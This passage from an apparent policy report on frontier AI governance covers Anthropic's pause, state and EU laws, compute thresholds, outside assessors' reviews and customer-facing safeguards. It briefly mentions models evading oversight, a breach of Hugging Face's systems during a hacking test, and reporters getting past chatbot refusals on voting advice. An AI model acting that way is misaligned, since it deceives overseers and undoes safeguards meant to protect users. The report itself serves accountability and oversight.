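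Critics can use the same dates to argue that the old rule did little to restrain Anthropic, because it applied only while compliance was cheap. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost, so the rule had never required a very expensive sacrifice. The company removed the rule in February and met the AI-research threshold less than nine months later.

The critics are right that the public has mostly lost the ability to tell in advance when Anthropic would have to stop. Whether the old rule would have held in November is much less certain, because the board could have changed it then, as it did in February.

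The public goals that partly replaced the rule have a mixed record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that in February the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would build a better way to find jailbreaks by January 1, 2027. It finished almost three months early, which suggests that a public target can speed up difficult work. But the company was free to retire another goal in October with part of the work unfinished, as long as it reported the change.

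In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October by saying that it had held back Mythos for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. If so, Anthropic still took costly precautions after dropping its unilateral promise. But Amodei, its CEO, chose these examples himself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances.

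### What the November determination required

On November 10, Anthropic concluded from a forecast that it had met the AI-research threshold. This finding did not require it to stop training or withdraw a model.

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models
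- assess its models' alignment systematically
- find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty participants can
- report on all of this, with outside review

Much of this work was already under way or finished. According to a footnote, the list summarizes commitments made elsewhere and adds no new plans. Many of those commitments are the public goals, which are not binding.

The recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither attackers backed by leading states nor its own employees, including the CEO, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic does not have to meet these standards, but it has to discuss in its risk reports whether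 it meets them. The next report is due by February 2027.

The commitments that depend on competitors probably did not apply either. One commitment to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Such evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, in a November essay, that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The other applies only if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have the risk under control, and there was little public sign of that evidence.

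The policy is also unclear about whether the duties for a "highly capable" model begin when Anthropic determines that the company as a whole has met the threshold, or only when a particular model qualifies. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold, but it had determined that the company had met the threshold while concluding that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not.

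The old policy would probably have required more, because from March 2025 it had a separate threshold, with required safeguards, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. The new duties may also change. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, the company warned investors in its November 2 filing that it might rewrite the policy.

### The pause announced on November 30

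Twenty days after the determination, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. News reports described two separate measures. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the release of new advanced models to the general public so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, so that model does not yet exist.

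The training delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. Anthropic wants the time to protect its models' weights and improve alignment. It is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning its training data, and replacing some outside software with its own. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei says will recover "some (but far from all) of the delay".

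Amodei also announced that Anthropic will experiment with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic paused at its own discretion, not because its written policy required it. Amodei's essay describes these steps as voluntary and unilateral, a first move toward following laws that Amodei would like Congress to pass, and says the company hopes "to formalize over time" what it is doing. If the policy had required the steps, they would already be formal. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought it appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

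The policy may still have influenced what the company did with the time. The policy's main recommendations at the AI-research threshold include security for the weights and better alignment. The determination on November 10 may also have made a delay easier to justify inside the company. But Amodei said that the decision was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. Other motives are possible. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had just gone public, that protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

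The announcement is evidence against the strongest version of the collective-action argument, because Anthropic slowed down alone in a race that its CEO considers close. Investors did not seem to mind, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But Anthropic may not have given up much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

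These estimates depend on an uncertain model of how AI progress works, but they illustrate that delaying one training run by six weeks does not delay all of a company's work by six weeks, especially while its other research continues. A pause that does little to delay dangerous capabilities can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to make the weights harder to steal before it has a more dangerous model.

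Discretion lets a company act on a danger that its policy did not foresee, or before a threshold requires it to. It also lets the company end a pause when it chooses. Under the old rule, a pause would have lasted until adequate safeguards were in place. This time, Anthropic says it may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but the policy does not specify how much progress would be enough. A software firm waiting for the next model therefore cannot tell from the policy when the model will arrive or what Anthropic must have fixed by then.

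## Legal duties and outside checks

Anthropic's pause was voluntary, but parts of developers' frameworks now have legal force. Since January 1, 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union requires developers to assess and limit severe risks. All three laws leave companies to write most of the details themselves, so the laws' effect depends largely on whether outsiders can check the companies' work.

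### Three laws for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. They must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

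- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests models against them
- applies safeguards and reviews them before release or extensive internal use
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased weights
- responds to incidents
- manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

SB 53 does not set thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough, so a company can be fined for breaking a strict promise that a less careful rival never made. Whatever their frameworks contain, large developers must publish a report on catastrophic risk with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

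Amendments in early 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely in line with California's law. The RAISE Act allows less time to report incidents than California's law does, and it creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" regardless of the developer's revenue. A Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Under the code's safety chapter, developers assess four risks (weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and send a framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable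 in safety to one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. California requires a company only to describe its approach to outside assessment.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25; the Commission can designate others |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Any provider of such a model on the EU market |
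| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
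| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. In California, the publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by the attorney general probably matter more than the fine.

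The reporting duty in California's SB 53 is also narrow. It covers "critical safety incidents", which are thefts of or tampering with weights that cause death or injury, losses of control that cause death or injury, catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The last category excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. A break-in that injures nobody may therefore not count. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether SB 53 would require a developer to report such an incident, even if its model was large enough for the law to apply.

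Congress could still override the state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. Amodei replied to critics that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version, but he conceded that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

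### How OpenAI answers two laws with one document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that California's SB 53 requires. In the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, so European regulators may know more about OpenAI's procedures than European customers do.

Much of the document assigns responsibility and sets deadlines. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying in California. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, and its board oversees the risks there. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least once a year and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. When it accepts the remaining risk from a model, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them.

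OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. It promises to act sooner if something seriously undermines its case for accepting the risk, such as a major incident or a new use of the model inside OpenAI's systems.

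Some of OpenAI's commitments are loose. It "may" ask outside experts for help. Its incident plan describes how staff sort and investigate reports from monitoring systems, employees, users, regulators and the press, but commits OpenAI only to notifying authorities "within the required deadlines", which it doesn't list. The document covers models OpenAI has released and, only "in some cases", the risk that models it uses internally get around oversight.

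One practical reason for a separate document is that the law and the Preparedness Framework define severe harm differently. A separate document also lets a company make ambitious promises in its own framework without making each one a possible violation. But the stronger promises are then in the document that is harder to enforce. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, made this criticism of Anthropic, which has a similar "frontier compliance framework". According to Mowshowitz, Calvin considers that framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal use. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages the risk from internal use, but the company can do so without setting a firm limit. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

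A developer's voluntary policy is not completely separate from its legal duties. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them, so a company that misdescribed its safeguards in its voluntary policy could still violate the law. However, changing that policy would be easier than explaining a breach of the one the law requires.

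### Which models the compute thresholds cover

Lawmakers chose training compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before a model is finished and more compute has generally produced more capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, the California and New York threshold, and often considerably less. This is a strong reason to doubt that the threshold is low enough.

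Whether the two figures are comparable depends on what each includes. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that its figure also includes training after the first stage, so the two are at least roughly comparable.

California's rule also means that a model can cross the line through updates. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then updates it twice, using 2 × 10^25 each time:

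- after the first update: 7 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25, below the threshold
- after the second: 9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26, above it

If the company instead trained an equally capable model from scratch with a more efficient method, the count would start again from zero.

The EU counts more computation than California does, because its total covers activities meant to improve a model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention. The EU's threshold is also ten times lower. Its rules therefore probably cover many of the Claude models that California's miss, though Anthropic has not said how far below 10^26 operations each one is.

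Anthropic could still be subject to SB 53 despite Kaplan's disclosure. A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, and Anthropic could have several, since Kaplan said only that "most" of its models fall below it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. However, the duties to report on releases and incidents apply to particular models, so SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish the same information about its smaller models, though it can do so voluntarily, as it does in system cards. A rival that never trained a model above the 10^26 threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable its models were.

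This gap is likely to grow. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, developers could match a 10^26 model two years later with about a ninth of the compute:

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

That is barely above the EU's threshold and would fall below it within a few more months. The Commission can adjust the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

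Since June, Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That is hard to confirm, since Anthropic does not have other companies' training figures. Most laboratories keep them secret, so outsiders usually cannot tell which models the law covers.

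A lower threshold would cover more models but would still measure what went into them. McCandlish wants rules to also consider capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that companies base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One difficulty is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning.

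### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A government that receives a risk report still needs someone who can judge it. METR has reviewed risk reports for Anthropic several times in 2026, with very different levels of access.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined in October whether Anthropic had justified its claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not check the underlying evidence.

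Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

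The reason for the low risk matters because limited capability is the one protection that weakens with every new model. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic cannot reuse the July conclusion for a much stronger model without better evidence about its alignment and monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, given how critical the review was. Still, the veto seriously limits this kind of arrangement, because the public might never see a review that a company blocked.

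METR's November work on AI research had the opposite problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

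METR had that access but still wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public gives them some reason to do so. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

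Anthropic has since offered better terms. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on October 15 the company announced it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessors. They also got company hardware and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The October review came out five days later, but METR had agreed to it under the old terms. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will verify safety practices and report incidents.

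### Assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit, but it also means the public learns of failures later.

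OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on November 16. Each has a different task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
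| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behavior such as deception and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the assessors will see material that outsiders normally do not, including models' unedited reasoning, records of past training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

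Transluce says its arrangement with OpenAI is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which are some of the information the public most needs after the Hugging Face breach. The unredacted findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

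*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

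NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would give an employee with a complaint about management good reason to stay silent.

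OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. These are fair points in defense of a pilot, but they don't show that the pilot delivers what Altman promised. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but says the program falls short of the pledge.

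The four also differ in their independence from OpenAI. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one incentive to please OpenAI, but it still depends on the company for access and hopes to do a larger assessment in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That work may well make models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than an assessment whose findings OpenAI cannot choose. Transluce's pilot runs into January and Apollo's runs for months longer, so for now the program can be judged only by its terms.

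### The AI Safety Index

While METR and the embedded assessors examine one company in depth, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine, mostly using public documents. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

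One area covers safety frameworks. Its four indicators are how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the process.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
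| Mistral | F | F |

The index found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executive approval. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, and the index attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation.

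The demand for numerical thresholds is less convincing than the demand for audits. Magic's threshold soon went out of date, and xAI received a D despite its numerical limits. A threshold helps only if someone has to act on it, and according to the index, xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

The panel that assigned the grades could not inspect private evidence, so a company that writes clearly about its safeguards has an advantage over one that has good safeguards but says little about them. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy. One indicator, outside the framework category, gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized,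 but a company could disagree with that statement for reasons unrelated to its safety practices.

The index is most useful for finding large differences, such as between a company with a detailed framework and a company with none. It is less useful for choosing between a company graded C+ and one graded C, especially in December, because its evidence ends before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's own incidents and the arrival of outside assessors at either company.

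## What a business receives from the model's developer

The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI study the developers' own models and safeguards, not the products other companies build with them. A software firm that builds such a product has to work from what the developer gives its customers, and each item helps with only some of the firm's decisions.

| What the firm gets | What it helps the firm decide | What it leaves out |
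|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Whether the developer allows the planned use, and which uses need human review | How accurate the product must be |
| System card | Which model to choose, based partly on tests for severe risks | How the model behaves with the firm's own instructions, data and tools |
| Technical documentation and safety advice | How to connect the model, and which precautions to consider | Which test results are good enough for a launch |
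| Moderation tools | Which kinds of unsafe text to block | False statements in polite, ordinary text |
| Contract terms | Whether to accept the developer's conditions on data and access | What the firm owes its own customers when the product fails |
| Notice of changes | When to test again or move to another version | Whether the new version works in this product |

The bicycle shop gets even less. Its contract is with the software firm, and the developer may not know that the shop exists.

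### Anthropic's rules for its customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who use the company's own apps and to businesses that reach Claude through its programming interface, a cloud provider or a reseller. It also applies to the end users of products built on Claude. If the shop's assistant runs on Claude, the policy covers both the shop and its customers, although the customers have probably never read it.

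Most of the policy is a list of banned uses, such as fraud and weapons development. The part closest to a procedure covers high-risk recommendations in 11 areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. Before a business passes on such a recommendation or acts on it, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. The business must also tell the affected person that it used AI. Anthropic makes exceptions for some decisions that are wholly in the person's favor. For example, where the law allows, an insurer can pay a claim in full without human review, but a reduced payment still requires review.

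If the model controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it. Something other than the model must enforce the limits on speed, force or temperature.

Under these rules, the shop's assistant has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. If the manager uses Claude to rank job applicants or set shifts, a qualified person has to review the result. But none of the 11 areas covers advice on whether a bicycle is safe to ride, so the high-risk rules don't require a mechanic to check an answer about a cracked fork.

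Anthropic also lets its customers decide how well their products must perform. The policy doesn't set an acceptable error rate, a testing method or a condition for switching a product off. A customer that builds an agent is responsible for making sure the agent's actions comply with the policy, including those it takes through browsers and other connected systems.

The developer's rules also change. *Anthropic API usage policy*, from the outside tracker ConductAtlas, lists November 12, 2026, as the date the current version took effect. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes an earlier version, which applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. The current version has no such general limit and explicitly covers decisions about job applicants and workers. A company that read only the older rules might not realize that its internal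 hiring tool now needs a qualified reviewer.

### OpenAI's tools and advice

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API, which checks text for unsafe content, and adds that some firms may prefer to build their own filters. The API would help if the shop's assistant produced threats or sexual content, but it would not catch a polite message promising a refund that the shop doesn't offer.

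OpenAI also offers safety identifiers, codes that a firm attaches to each user's requests. The firm creates each code by scrambling a username or email address, so OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the codes help the company trace high-risk requests and block one person instead of the firm's whole organization. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* adds that they let OpenAI give the firm more useful feedback when it detects a violation. The codes are optional, but without them, one abusive visitor to the bicycle shop's website could lead OpenAI to cut off every shop that uses the same assistant.

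Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI released written policies that builders can adapt to protect teenagers from risks such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. OpenAI describes the policies as a starting point that doesn't reflect all of its internal safeguards, so a firm that relies on them alone will probably protect teenagers less well than OpenAI does.

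The company also recommends red-teaming an application with a wide range of inputs, but developers restrict which tests customers may run. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* bans unsolicited safety testing, and Anthropic forbids customers to jailbreak its models without prior authorization. These rules probably mean that a firm may test its own product but not attack the developer's safeguards. That distinction is hard to apply when the product consists mostly of the developer's model, so a firm planning aggressive tests should ask the developer first.

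### The documentation that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had to inform companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. The required contents include:

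- the tasks the model is meant for and the rules on acceptable use
- how the model works with other software and hardware
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, where applicable

Developers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to answer builders' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The Act exempts models released under free and open-source licenses, unless they pose systemic risk.

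The list covers what an engineer needs to connect the model. It doesn't specifically include test results, although a builder could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without them. The Act requires the developer to give this documentation to companies that provide an AI system, but not to companies that only use one. The software firm can therefore ask the developer for it, while the bicycle shop has to rely on what the software firm passes on.

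### Notice of changes

Developers often let a business choose a dated version of a model (a snapshot) and announce in advance when they will retire it. A snapshot keeps the weights the same, but developers still update the usage policy and the filters around the model as people find new jailbreaks. A bicycle shop's AI assistant could start refusing to explain how to cut a rusted lock even though nobody had changed the model or the shop's instructions. If a software firm supplies the assistant, the firm might also switch to another model without telling the shop.

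### Which safeguards carry over

Whether a safeguard carries over depends on where it operates. Training changes the weights, so its effects remain wherever the model is deployed. A classifier runs on a server and protects only the requests that pass through that server. Standing instructions and on-screen notices apply only in the app that includes them.

| How the business uses the model | What carries over | What may be missing or weaker |
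|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Training, instructions, filters, monitoring and notices | Control over settings |
| Programming interface | Training, usage policy and the developer's real-time filters | The app's instructions and notices |
| Cloud resale | Training and the developer's usage policy | Some filters and monitoring, depending on the cloud company's arrangement |
| Fine-tuned version | Outside filters, if the developer still runs the model | Some trained behavior, including refusals |
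| Downloadable weights | Original training and license terms | The developer's filters, monitoring and account checks |

For the 2024 elections, Anthropic applied different measures depending on where customers used Claude. It modified prompts on Claude.ai, audited how customers used its API, and worked with Amazon and Google to detect misuse on their clouds.

In 2026 the app again received extra protections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes instructions on political neutrality that the company adds to every Claude.ai conversation. Users who ask about voter registration or polling places also see a banner directing them to TurboVote, a service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a similar partnership with Democracy Works, along with live vote counts from the Associated Press. A firm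 building its own chatbot for voters would have to write comparable instructions and arrange a reliable source of election information itself.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a business's own examples, makes earlier safety test results less reliable. It can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the examples are harmless, so a business should repeat its safety tests afterward. A business that downloads a model's weights can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and the developer can't cut off its access, but the developer also can't fix flaws in that copy.

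### The test on voting questions

Anthropic and a group of testers disagreed publicly about one of these differences just before the US midterm elections. On November 2, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Much of the evidence came from a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

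Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The testers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to the products word for word. The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races, and by late October the testers had analyzed 151,872 answers.

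In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, includes Anthropic's response. Michael Aciman, a company spokesperson, said the testers had done part of their research through the API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web in a separate internal test and found them comparable.

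Both statements could be true. The TurboVote banner appears in the app, but it wouldn't correct a wrong date in Claude's answer. So a comparison of the answers alone could find no difference, even though app users also saw a link to a better source. Because the comparison was internal, outsiders can't easily judge how thorough it was.

Neither side's account is reassuring for a business that builds on Claude. If Anthropic is right, customers of the programming interface can miss safeguards that the public gets in the app, though according to the testers, those safeguards did little to make the answers more accurate.

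The objection is at least two years old. Bloomberg's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024) pointed out that an earlier study had used programming interfaces, which don't exactly reproduce what consumers see on the web. That is a fair reason for a voter to be cautious about the results, but for a software firm whose product uses the same interface, such a test may be more relevant than a test of the consumer app.

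### Why the developer's test results are not enough

In April, Anthropic had tested Claude on 600 election-related prompts, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. That test measured whether Claude refused to help with election abuse and agreed to help with ordinary political work. The outside testers in October checked facts such as registration deadlines, so their findings don't contradict Anthropic's scores. The testers may also have used newer models.

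In another test, Anthropic found that the two models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. A model can search for current information only if the builder has enabled search. Even then, it can still use a bad source or misread a good one, so a firm that needs correct dates has to check them.

A product's users also affect how much a particular weakness matters. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company reported that about 0.51% of the Claude.ai conversations in its sample were about elections or voting. Suppose a third of those conversations contained an error:

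- on Claude.ai: 0.51% × 1/3 ≈ 0.17% of all conversations
- in an app used only for voting questions: 100% × 1/3 ≈ 33%

The same weakness could be hard to see in the developer's overall figures and still ruin the specialist's product.

In the voting study, the AI products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A business whose customers write in Spanish would not see this difference in an average based mostly on English.

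How people phrase or repeat a request matters too. In a smaller test, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. According to Bot Mutiny, reporters got around most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry. Four of the five then produced lists of candidates for at least some of the invented voters. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to draw out a particular response and didn't represent normal use. That is a reasonable objection to using the result to estimate how often this happens, but a shop's AI assistant will deal with many ordinary customers who are in a hurry and ask twice.

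The bicycle shop's everyday risks depend mostly on data and tools that no developer has tested. The developer's results can help the software firm rule out a poor model, but they can't help it check whether the model is set up well.

### Cheating among groups of agents

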